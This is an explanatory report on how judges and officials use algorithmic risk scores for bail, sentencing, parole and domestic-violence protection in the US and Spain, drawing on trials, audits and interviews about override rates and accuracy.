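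The trial randomised by case, so the same judge saw the score and recommendation in about half of the cases and decided the rest without them. Differences in strictness between judges therefore could not distort the result. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests, using interim data that covered about 40% of the cases in the trial. The table gives percentages calculated from the counts in their paper.

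| | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Signature bond where the tool recommended cash bail | 56.7% | 48.4% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The judge matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, and the overall use of cash bail hardly changed.

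Despite the missing outcomes, the researchers can measure how the score changes the number of needless cash bails without knowing how many there were to begin with. Suppose defendants are randomly assigned to two groups of 1,000, and about the same number in each would behave if they got a signature bond. Nobody knows that number. But if the judge gives signature bonds to 620 people who then behave in one group and to 600 in the other, the judge must have set cash bail for about 20 fewer people who would have behaved in the first group, whether the unknown total is 700 or 800.

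Showing the judge the score did not significantly change how often the judge imposed needless cash bail or gave signature bonds to people who went on to miss court or face a new arrest. This was true for men and women and for white and non-white defendants. With the score, the judge agreed with the tool a little more often but was right about as often as without it.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial by Kosuke Imai and co-authors, also found little overall effect. It reported tentative signs that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky. If real, these opposite effects could partly cancel out in an average.

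Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the tool would have performed if it had decided alone. The court never used it that way, so they could only calculate upper and lower limits on its performance. Even so, the tool would clearly have set needless cash bail more often than the judge, especially for non-white defendants, and the number of risky people it would have released generally did not differ significantly from the judge's. The researchers also gave Llama 3, a language model from 2024, the same facts about each defendant, and it too was harsher than the judge.

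Whether the judge or the tool did better depends partly on how the two types of error are weighted. For new violent crime, the judge did better if a needless cash bail is considered at least 0.35 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who then commits such a crime. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if a needless bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as the missed date. Below these values the results were inconclusive, and the tool was not clearly better under any weighting the researchers tried.

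The violent-crime comparison puts the tool at a disadvantage. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, often because of other risks, but only about 5% of the defendants had a new violent offence on record, so most of those recommendations were bound to count as errors on this measure.

### Why the two studies disagree

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their tool, while the Dane County judge did better than the PSA. Much of the difference could come from how each study treats the cut-off. Angelova and colleagues moved the cut-off until the tool released as many people as the judge did, so their comparison did not penalize a tool for being too harsh. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's recommendations unchanged, and these called for cash bail far more often than the judge did.

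Both results could be true of the same judge and tool. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 defendants would commit misconduct if released. For simplicity, the example assumes that everyone assigned bail stays in jail.

| Who decides | People given bail | Needless bail | Released and commits misconduct | Total errors | Misconduct among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 185 | 135 | 320 | 18.0% |
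| Tool, at its own cut-off | 360 | 250 | 90 | 340 | 14.1% |
| Tool, at the judge's release rate | 250 | 165 | 115 | 280 | 15.3% |

In this example, the judge makes fewer errors than the tool does at the tool's own cut-off, much as in Dane County. If the cut-off is set to release the same share of defendants as the judge does, the tool makes fewer errors, as in the mid-Atlantic city. The judge is worse at ranking defendants but better at choosing how many to release, at least if both kinds of error are equally bad. A court could then improve on both the judge and the tool by keeping the tool's ranking and changing the cut-off.

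This also explains why a lenient override can be sensible even when the tool ranks defendants well. In the mid-Atlantic city, the reported averages imply that about 29% of the released defendants with the top score committed misconduct. That is twice the rate of other released defendants, but about seven in ten of those with the top score did not commit misconduct. Whether a 29% risk justifies jail depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would not commit misconduct compared with releasing someone who would, which can't be determined from the tool or the study.

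Other differences make the gap less surprising. The city built its tool from its own defendants' records and updated it several times, whereas the recommendation in Dane County came from a different tool and a local formula. Angelova and colleagues counted a missed court date or a new arrest as the same outcome and looked at who left jail. The trial measured each outcome separately and looked at the type of bond instead of release, although some people given cash bail pay it and go home.

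The number of judges matters too. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe "the same human judge" deciding both groups of cases, while the other study covers 62 judges whose results varied widely. If Dane County's judge performed like the best 10% of judges in the mid-Atlantic city, the two studies would hardly conflict. A trial with one or a few judges is good evidence of how those judges respond to a score, but not of how judges in general would.

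The studies also tested different things. Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city saw the score, so that study cannot show whether they would have done better or worse without it. The Dane County trial tested this and found that the score made little difference.

### What happens when judges follow more often

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), RAND, an American research institute, measured how much judges vary in how often they follow the tool. When it recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. When judges departed from the tool, they often gave more weight than it did to criminal history or the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, earlier occupation and area helped predict how often the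 judge followed the tool, but half of the variation remained unexplained.

Judges who followed release recommendations the most released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed them the least, yet defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the tool more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if judges who seldom follow the tool did so more often, more defendants could be released without affecting public safety.

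That conclusion fits the mid-Atlantic data, in which judges who released more people did not have higher misconduct rates among those they released. It would follow if the two groups of judges had similar defendants and the reluctant judges, when they began releasing more people, chose the same sort of people as their colleagues did. The conclusion also covers only recommendations to release. A judge who followed every recommendation to detain would jail more people, and in Dane County the tool made most of its extra errors by recommending detention.

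### How much these tools have changed decisions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in bail, sentencing and parole, and concluded that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. They give the Dane County trial particular weight because of its design. They say that judges who saw the score followed it 70% of the time, but 70% is the rate of agreement in cases where the judge had not seen the score.

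"Modest" doesn't quite fit some of the older evidence. In a 2019 analysis cited in the review, Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a risk tool. If courts had been locking up half of all defendants, that would bring the share down to about 39%, a large change. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and many places, like Kentucky, adopt a tool as part of a wider reform, so the trial deserves more weight even though it covers only one county.

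The review also reports that researchers disagree about how bad judges are at prediction. In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions by a machine-learning model and estimated that it could cut misconduct by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Ashesh Rambachan later used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. That is a minimum, so it is consistent with the 90% that Angelova and colleagues found elsewhere. Such estimates can depend heavily on what a researcher assumes about judges' aims.

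In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no evidence that judges rely too much on the tools, which they think should ease fears of automation bias. Their conclusion seems right on average for bail in American courts. But an average might not reveal that a judge defers to the score on busy days, and the reviewers call for studies that follow judges for longer. Most tools in use are simple point systems, and the best studies cover only a few of them, so it is unclear whether judges would respond differently to a more accurate one.

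## Risk scores at sentencing in Virginia and Pennsylvania

In the mid-Atlantic city, the law let bail judges consider only whether a defendant would miss court or face a new arrest, so researchers had a standard for identifying wrong decisions. A sentencing judge is supposed to weigh the risk of another crime alongside the seriousness of the offense and the offender's blame for it, and judges have long shown leniency for mitigating facts such as youth. A judge who spares a high-risk 19-year-old from prison has departed from the score, but may have predicted the risk correctly and given more weight to another consideration.

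Virginia and Pennsylvania gave sentencing judges risk assessment tools in the hope of sending fewer people to prison. Judges in Virginia followed the tool's recommendations less than half the time, and many judges in Pennsylvania hardly knew their state had a tool.

### What Virginia's form scored

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole, lengthened sentences for violent crime and required offenders to serve at least 85% of their terms. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and directed a new sentencing commission to use a risk score to identify suitable offenders. The commission tested a tool in six court circuits and launched a revised version statewide on 1 July 2002.

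Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the effects of Virginia's risk assessment form after its introduction. The form applied to people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's voluntary sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor filled it in after conviction. The state's sentencing commission designed the form by examining 1,500 nonviolent offenders to find which facts predicted a new felony conviction within three years of returning to the community. The form recorded the type of offence, any additional offences, sex, age, employment, marital status, recent arrests or confinement, earlier felony convictions and earlier adult incarcerations.

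Age strongly affected the score. Being under 30 added 13 points, more than the nine added for five or more earlier incarcerations. On those two questions alone, a 20-year-old who had never been incarcerated scored higher than a man with five prison terms who was old enough to get no points for age. The older man would also get points for his convictions, so his total could still be higher.

The commission set the cut-off to identify the lowest-risk 25%. For anyone below it, the cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", just under the guidelines' recommended sentence. The alternative was probation or a shorter stay in jail for people facing more than a year in prison, and probation or another sentence without confinement for people facing jail.

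Judges had to give written reasons for any sentence outside the guidelines, but the tick only widened the range of sentences that counted as within them. A judge could therefore ignore the tick and impose the usual sentence without giving a reason, whereas bail judges in Kentucky had to give a reason, if only a couple of words long.

### The comparison at the cut-off

To find out whether the tick influenced sentences, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, as Albright did with Kentucky's risk levels. The comparison would be unreliable if officials had adjusted the points to get favoured defendants a tick, but the two groups did not differ noticeably in age, race, recent convictions or recommended sentence.

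Defendants who just missed the tick were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. In an appendix to the later version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) put the difference in sentence length at 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months. The margin of error is wide, from a few days to more than three months.

Overall, judges followed 44% of the recommendations for diversion and also diverted 16% of defendants who had no recommendation. About 30% of defendants who appeared eligible never had a form completed, and commission staff told the researchers that this was more likely when a plea bargain had already fixed the sentence. Guilty pleas account for nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia, and prosecutors, who are elected, have a large say in the sentences that follow. Prosecutors were therefore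 partly responsible for some of the departures that the study attributes to judges.

### Incarceration and reoffending

The cut-off comparison covers only defendants who scored near the cut-off. To measure the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible defendants before and after July 2002, with ineligible defendants as the control group.

Incarceration did not fall. The state had designed the tool only to recommend leniency, and judges gave shorter sentences to some people with a tick. But the tool also made some sentences longer, apparently because judges counted a missing tick against the defendant. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest.

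Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders had the opposite design and also backfired. A high score raised the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and no score lowered it. After Virginia introduced the tool in 2001, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges suggested to the researchers that this happened because a low score gave them a second opinion to point to if a lenient sentence went wrong. Albright proposed the same explanation for bail decisions. Stevenson and Doleac favour this explanation because the score ranked offenders without showing how likely any of them was to reoffend, so judges could not easily have learned from it that rapists were less dangerous than they had thought. The evidence is indirect, though, since nobody observed why judges became more lenient.

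Judges using the nonviolent tool had shifted punishment from people with low scores to people with high ones, which should have reduced crime even with the same number of people behind bars. But Stevenson and Doleac found no clear reduction. The share of defendants convicted of a new felony within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When they counted from release instead of sentencing, the rise was 1.6 points and statistically significant, but new felony charges over the same period did not clearly increase.

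In the cut-off comparison, defendants who just missed the tick, and so spent more time locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven. This counts against one possible explanation, that prison makes people more likely to offend later, which would cancel out the benefit of confining those at high risk.

The tool's limited accuracy is a more plausible explanation. A randomly chosen person who reoffended would have a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers' own model, which used more facts and a more flexible method, reached only 59%. Both figures are low partly because the form covered people with similar, fairly minor offences. The score still contained some information. Among people who avoided jail, those in the top tenth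 of scores reoffended about 14 percentage points more often than those in the bottom tenth. It is unclear how much of that information judges already had from reading the file.

Judges also used the tool less over time. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who were diverted fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the results. One judge said of the tool, "I also don't go to psychics." A lack of alternatives may explain some refusals to divert, since other research found that judges were more likely to divert low-risk defendants in counties that offered an alternative such as mental health treatment.

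### Youth as a risk and as a reason for mercy

Age is among the best predictors of crime, so a form designed to predict it will give young people high scores. But judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are more impulsive and more easily led, and many will grow out of breaking the law. More data would not resolve this conflict, because a judge can accept that a 20-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 45-year-old and still think the younger one deserves less punishment.

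Suppose a court has 100 prison places for 200 thieves, half of them young and half older. If left free, 30 of the young thieves and 20 of the older ones would reoffend. A court that followed risk alone would imprison the young and prevent 30 people from reoffending. Imprisoning the older group instead would prevent 20. A judge may knowingly accept ten more reoffenders in order to spare the young, and no dataset can show whether that is too many.

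Virginia's judges do seem to have made something like this trade-off. Defendants under 23, who made up about 27% of those eligible for the tool, received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. Even so, relative to older defendants, the tool raised their chance of incarceration by about 4 percentage points and lengthened their sentences by about 12%.

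Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. The relative increase in incarceration for young defendants would have been between 8 and 16 points, depending on how each recommendation is translated into a sentence. Judges prevented roughly half to three-quarters of that increase by departing from the tool. They also lost much of whatever crime reduction the tool could have offered, because they were unwilling to act on youth, one of its strongest predictors.

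Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research probably exaggerated judges' prediction errors by counting leniency towards young defendants as a mistake. The criticism applies most clearly to sentencing. In bail cases where the law allows judges to consider only risk, such leniency may be humane, but it falls outside what they are supposed to decide.

To see whether judges were also correcting the tool where its predictions were wrong, Stevenson and Doleac checked whether departures matched the risk estimates of their own model, and found that they did not. As far as the court records show, judges were about as likely to depart from a good prediction as from a bad one. A judge might have noticed something in the courtroom that neither the form nor the model included, but if so, it did not measurably reduce reoffending.

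### Racial gaps in Virginia

White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence, although the form did not include race. The largest contributors to the gap in scores were earlier incarceration and characteristics that are not offences, namely employment, sex and marital status.

Even so, the tool did not measurably widen racial gaps in sentencing across the state, perhaps because judges were already giving Black defendants harsher sentences. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase of up to 12% in the length of Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Among judges whose decisions changed most at the cut-off, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. This is concerning, but Stevenson and Doleac could identify those judges only roughly, and they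 may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

The table shows how sentences differed between defendants with the same risk score, recommended sentence and judge. The percentages are converted from estimates in the 2023 appendix.

| Defendants | Compared with | Difference in sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | Older | 23% shorter |
| Women | Men | 12% shorter |
| Married | Unmarried | 8% shorter |
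| Unemployed | Not unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | Not Black, nearly all white | 13% longer |

These estimates also control for the researchers' own risk score, which included race as a predictor, so differences in predicted reoffending are unlikely to explain the last row. Differences missing from the records, such as the quality of the defence lawyer or the terms of a plea bargain, might explain it.

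### Pennsylvania's mandate

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature passed a law, Pennsylvania Statutes' *Adoption of risk assessment instrument*, requiring the state's sentencing commission to adopt a tool for courts to use "to help determine the appropriate sentence". The commission took almost a decade to adopt one. Between 2017 and 2019 it received more than 100 public testimonies, most of them strongly opposed. Civil liberties groups and community organisations said the tool would perpetuate racial bias, and probation officers said it would add to their work. In WITF's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms* (2019), Representative Stephens, the commission's vice-chair, said "we need to put this to bed and move on to other issues". A bill, the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *HB1799* (2019), would have removed the instrument from the list of things the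 commission must publish.

The commission could not legally drop the tool, so it removed the parts that people objected to most. Pruss (2023) describes the changes in *Ghosting the Machine*. Unlike an earlier version, the final version does not show the judge a defendant's score or how it compares with other people's. The commission also switched from predicting rearrest to predicting reconviction, because critics had argued that arrests partly reflect racial profiling. Outside reviewers from Carnegie Mellon University advised it to discard the high-risk category as inaccurate, but it kept the category and raised the cut-off. It also dropped a separate scale for violent crime.

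The tool applies to people who go to trial or plead guilty without an agreed sentence, except in drink-driving cases. It adds up points for facts such as age, sex and earlier convictions, to a maximum of 18. Someone under 21 gets five points for age, and someone over 49 gets none. If the total is typical, a small box on the sentencing form reads "NA". If it is low or high, the box reads "Additional Information", a suggestion that the judge order a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background. Because the same words cover both the lowest and the highest risks, the judge has to guess which applies.

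This design could reduce imprisonment only if the box led a judge to order a report the judge would not otherwise have ordered, and the report then led the judge to choose a different sentence.

### Why judges ignored it

Pruss, then at the University of Pittsburgh, interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five counties, along with three probation officers and four current or former commission staff. Only two judges said they regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". One judge refused to believe the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check.

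The sample of fifteen is small, and 83% of the judges Pruss approached did not take part. But judges who agree to discuss a risk tool probably know more about it than most, and some declined because they knew nothing about it. Pruss also discloses that she has campaigned against such technology and that she hired two consultants from a community group, the Coalition to Abolish Death by Incarceration, to help with the questions. The commission had no such leanings, and its own early analysis found that judges ordered reports no more often after the tool came into use.

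The judges' doubts about algorithms were mostly secondary reasons for such behaviour, although the usual explanation is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice, often after seeing it make mistakes. Many of the judges worried about bias or about reducing a person to a number, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot." But a small majority supported using risk assessment somewhere in the criminal process. A judge who called themselves a "cheerleader" for such tools simply preferred the more detailed one that the county's probation officers already used.

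Pruss blames the organisation around the judges instead. Counties had settled habits about pre-sentence reports. Some judges ordered one after every trial, others only in serious cases and others almost never, and none of them wanted to change. In Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two most populous counties, the reports mostly contained information a judge could get by talking to the defendant. The commission's concessions to its critics had also left a tool that gave judges very little information. Most judges did not know how the tool worked. The commission had planned six months of training from January 2020, but the pandemic disrupted it. One judge was attending an online training session in the background while Pruss interviewed them, so training might not have helped much anyway.

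Ignoring the tool may have spared some defendants time in jail. A report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant with a minor charge might spend that time in jail waiting for it. One judge told Pruss they would not keep a defendant in jail for another two months because of a computer program.

Pruss concludes that states should abandon risk assessment in criminal justice, because the tools cost a lot to develop and have shown no significant benefit. Her interviews support this well for Pennsylvania's tool, but they are weaker evidence against risk assessment in general, because hardly anyone used that tool and it was designed to influence only a preliminary step.

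### Where both states stand in 2026

Pennsylvania has kept its risk assessment tool. The 2010 mandate was still law in 2026, and that September the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* web page still listed the tool that took effect in July 2020. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*, the court "shall use" it. The commission has also revalidated the tool, meaning it rechecked the tool's predictions, according to its *Reports and Publications*. Revalidation can show whether the score still predicts reconviction, but not whether judges read the box. Judges may have become more familiar with the tool since Pruss published her study in 2023.

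Virginia revised its risk assessment form for nonviolent offenders in 2013 and removed the socioeconomic questions. Stevenson and Doleac found no change afterwards in incarceration, sentence length, racial gaps or reoffending, which would be consistent with judges already giving the form little weight. It is unclear whether courts still use the revised form in 2026. Virginia's 2025 law on human involvement would not require judges to treat the form differently, because they already made the final decision.

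### Protected values or restored biases

Judges in both states kept real authority over the sentence, and neither state got the drop in imprisonment it had hoped for. People disagree about whether judges used that authority well. Some say judges protected values that the tools left out, such as mercy for the young. Others say judges brought back the prejudices that a standard score was supposed to limit.

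In Virginia, the same judges who gave young defendants shorter sentences than their risk scores implied gave Black defendants longer ones. Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice Decision* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned each practising judge one of four descriptions of a drug offender, to test whether risk information changed how judges treated richer and poorer defendants. Stevenson and Doleac report that the information widened the gap in treatment. If so, some of the bias arises when judges interpret a score, and would be absent without one.

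Virginia's tool recommended only leniency, so judges who rejected a recommendation always imposed a harsher sentence than the tool proposed. In the simulations, sparing every low-risk defendant from confinement would have cut the share of eligible defendants incarcerated by about 19 percentage points. A more cautious version, which gives a year in jail to those who faced prison, would have cut it by about 7. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe strict adherence as a trade-off between less incarceration overall and longer sentences for young people. Judges who departed from the tool were more lenient toward young people with high scores than strict adherence would have been, but harsher toward many people with low scores.

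Pennsylvania's experience gives little support to either view, because a judge who never noticed the box was not rejecting it for any reason, good or bad. Virginia judges did see the tick but could refuse it without explanation, so the files do not show whether a given refusal came from a considered view of what the offender deserved, from prejudice, or from having nowhere else to send them.

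## Spanish risk scores that officials rarely change

Judges in Kentucky rejected about half of the release recommendations they heard, but Spanish officials using two other risk-scoring systems reportedly keep the computer's result about 95% of the time. RisCanvi scores prisoners in Catalonia and informs decisions on leave and parole. VioGén scores the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner, and the result sets their level of police protection. The figures are too old or too vague to support critics' inference that officials simply approve the computer's result, and VioGén's rules on changing a score inflate the agreement rate.

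### How RisCanvi scores a prisoner

Catalan prisons introduced the risk assessment tool RisCanvi ("risk change") in 2009. Staff are supposed to assess each prisoner every six months, but *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found longer gaps for most. Violent offenders go straight to the full version, which has 43 factors. Other prisoners get it if a ten-question screening shows they need it. The tool rates five risks separately: self-harm, violence in prison, breaking the terms of the sentence, reoffending of any kind and violent reoffending.

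Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit for the Catalan government, explains how the screening for violence in prison is scored. A convicted prisoner starts at −3. A history of violence, bad conduct in prison and a drug or alcohol problem each add three points, and a lack of money adds two. A convicted man with a violent history and no money therefore scores 2, below the cut-off of 5, and is rated "low". If staff also recorded a drug problem, he would reach the cut-off.

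AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decisions, wrote about RisCanvi some eleven years after its introduction. According to its article *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, about 750 people worked with the system every day. About 100 of them were "validators", who decided whether the computed level fitted what their colleagues had entered. They could choose a different level, and Singh and Castillo cite a March 2026 report in the newspaper Público of cases in which staff lowered a high score and gave their reasons.

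Jordi Camps, a rehabilitation official in the Catalan administration, told AlgorithmWatch that the risk level chosen by validators matched the one the software computed "in 95% of cases, if not more". Some accounts put the share of changed results at about 3%. Camps's statement is consistent with that figure but does not confirm it, because he gave no period, number of cases or breakdown by direction. Some "discrepancies" in a table in Dribia's audit are also around 3%, but they are differences between Dribia's reconstruction of the software and the live system, not between staff decisions and the software's results.

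### How VioGén sets police protection

Spain's Interior Ministry launched the VioGén program in 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman makes a complaint, an officer fills in a form with 35 yes-or-no items about matters such as weapons, threats and jealousy. The program adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels. At the lowest levels officers check on the woman occasionally, and at the highest they may guard her home and track the man's movements. They reassess an extreme case within 72 hours and a low-risk case every 60 days.

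The table shows the cut-offs for an earlier version of the form and the share of active cases at each level. Both come from *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms.

| Level | Points | Active cases, 2015 | Active cases, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unappreciated | up to 9.4 | 68.1% | 45.3% |
| Low | up to 21.9 | 26.1% | 41.8% |
| Medium | up to 34.7 | 5.6% | 12.0% |
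| High | up to 45.3 | 0.19% | 0.83% |
| Extreme | above 45.3 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The designers chose the cut-offs partly to keep the number of women at each level in proportion to the resources available to protect them. The level therefore reflects available resources as well as estimated danger, and an officer who confirms it also accepts a decision about how to allocate patrols.

Officers may raise the risk level but never lower it. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes the power to raise it as a safeguard against scores that are too low because of ambiguous questions or a badly timed interview.

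Eticas takes the 95% figure for VioGén from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) also attributes it to a study from that year. The figure therefore predates the 2019 form, which has since been replaced, and any later revision, so it does not show how officers behave now. Eticas also reports it both as 95% of cases and as 95% of officers. These are different claims, since a handful of officers could have made most of the changes.

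### Audits, replies and reforms

Dribia found that the full version of RisCanvi rated only 19% of the people who went on to reoffend as high risk, along with 6% of those who did not. It found no serious bias by sex, age or nationality in that version. It also found that the software had no documentation and that any change depended on one outside consultant. Dribia recommended a newer model, published code and an accuracy report at least every six months.

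The Catalan Justice Department cited the same audit to defend the tool, telling the newspaper Ara that RisCanvi had "a robust predictive capacity" (*Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*). Government sources put its success rate at 75% to 80%. A tool can reach a rate like that while missing most reoffenders. Singh and Castillo checked RisCanvi against 1,881 people released in 2019 and found that it was correct for 71.5% of them but missed 84% of those who returned to prison for a new crime within five years. Because 29% returned, a tool that rated nobody as high risk would have been correct for about 71%.

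Eticas published its own, more hostile audit, *Automating (In)Justice*, which criticises a lack of meaningful human oversight. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of RisCanvi's creators, replied in Euronews (2024) that the tool had changed since the period Eticas's data covered. But the replacement Dribia recommended had not arrived by mid-2026, when Singh and Castillo still described the older model as the one in use. They propose a simpler scoring system that would miss 31% of reoffenders and wrongly flag 28% of people who do not reoffend.

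VioGén has had less outside scrutiny. The Interior Ministry never took up Eticas' offer of a free, confidential audit, so Eticas relied on public records and interviews. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that 80% of the women interviewed had problems with the system and 35% knew their risk score. Eticas worked with an organisation of survivors, whose contacts may not be typical of all women in the system. A New York Times investigation carried by The Star, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on whether VioGén works.

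Spain then overhauled the system, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). By November 2024 VioGén had more than 100,000 active cases, about 85% of them rated as facing little risk. No override rate for the overhauled system is available to compare with the 2014 rate.

Researchers also disagree about whether the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, covers these tools. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* treats VioGén as probably high-risk. In *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, an assessment by a University of Valencia team, Martínez Garay (2025) doubts that either VioGén or RisCanvi counts as AI under the Act, because neither learns after deployment. That reading seems too narrow, since under the Act's definition a system "may" adapt but need not.

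### Whether the officials only ratify

Eticas concludes from the 95% that police officers are "delegating their agency onto the system", and says similarly that RisCanvi staff "seem to simply accept by default" what the program produces. An override rate alone cannot establish either claim. VioGén's one-way rule further weakens the inference about police, because an officer who thinks a level is too high has to leave it in place and is recorded as agreeing.

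The effect can be large. Suppose an officer ignores the computer and picks levels at random, in the proportions of active cases in 2015. The officer would pick a higher level than the computer in about 23% of cases and could change only those, so the computer's level would stand in the other 77% even though the officer never deferred to it. An agreement rate of 95% is well above 77%, but much of it could come from the rule.

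Changes to 5% of cases could also be significant, because fewer than 6% of active cases in 2015 were at medium risk or above. If officers raised the risk level in 5% of cases, many of them from low to medium, a large share of the women who got closer protection would have got it because of an officer's judgment. Neither Eticas nor AlgorithmWatch reports how far officers raised the levels.

Officials may also agree with a score for the innocent reason that they entered the information behind it. An officer who has just recorded a weapon, death threats and worsening violence will expect a high level and has no reason to change it. An officer who disagrees might also alter an answer, which would change the level without counting as an override. This explanation fits VioGén better than RisCanvi, where validators review what colleagues have entered. It also covers only the facts on the form. If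 a frightened woman leaves something out, the officer and the program may both underestimate the danger.

Comparing RisCanvi's errors with the number of results validators changed gives an upper limit on the share of errors they caught. Among the 1,881 people released in 2019, the program was wrong about roughly 536. If validators changed 5% of the results, or 94, they would have caught at most 18% of the errors, even if every change corrected one. This estimate is rough because Camps's 95% may not apply to that group, and because the calculation treats a "medium" rating as a prediction that the person will not reoffend.

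The 18% ceiling need not reflect carelessness by validators, because most of these errors came to light only after release, sometimes years later. Carlos Castillo, co-author of the 2026 study, told El País (2021) that people given the same 43 items predict reoffending about as well as the program does. Even a conscientious validator may therefore have no way of knowing which low-risk prisoners will reoffend. But a validator who cannot tell wrong risk levels from right ones is still only ratifying them.

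Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that officials have a self-protective reason to accept the program's score, because anyone who contradicts it has to justify the decision in a detailed report and takes the blame alone if things go wrong. Albright suggests that Kentucky's judges wanted similar cover. Martínez Cristóbal bases his argument on documents and theory, not measurements. It is plausible for a validator who lowers a prisoner's high score, but less so for VioGén, where an officer can only add protection and would be easier to blame for leaving a level too low than for raising it. One of his examples is an official who lowers an abuser's alert level, which VioGén's rules forbid. Lack of time may matter more for the police. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic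 increased their workload.

To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need the computed level, the final level and the outcome of each case. Dribia tested only the algorithm's results, Eticas did not have the case data, and Singh and Castillo say that a test with real users is still needed. There is no public record of how long officials spend on each case. For RisCanvi, adding the validators' final levels to the 17,500 releases that Singh and Castillo analysed would show whether the changed results predicted reoffending better than the originals. VioGén is harder to test. If an officer raises a woman's level and nobody attacks her, she may never have been in danger, or the extra patrols may have protected her. The police cannot withhold protection from a comparison group to find out which.

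### What the judge receives

A judge may rely on a risk score without recognizing it as one. In Catalonia, the judge who decides on parole receives a report from a prison team, and RisCanvi produces part of it. In a profile of his research, Castillo Ocaranza calls the tool the "centerpiece" of the process that leads to a parole petition. But according to AlgorithmWatch, judges believe that the prison administration makes the decision, not the algorithm. So a judge may mistake a risk level that a validator accepted by default for the opinion of professionals who know the prisoner. American bail judges, by contrast, know that a tool produced the scores they see, and they often depart from them.

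This also makes the score hard to challenge. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but prisoners cannot easily invoke it when an official has formally approved the result. Alejandro Huergo, a law professor, told AlgorithmWatch that the law has "a big hole for these cases". However, Castillo has found that RisCanvi tends to be more lenient than prison officials, so some prisoners may do better when staff defer to it.

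Police scores reach judges more openly. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* reports that the region has its own tool for partner violence, and that the questionnaire's results go to the judge as evidence in every case. The judge must weigh those results against their own view of the danger. Since 2019, VioGén has automatically attached a notice to the police assessment when it detects a risk of homicide or danger to children. The notice alerts judges and prosecutors and recommends a further expert evaluation, which could add evidence that the form missed.

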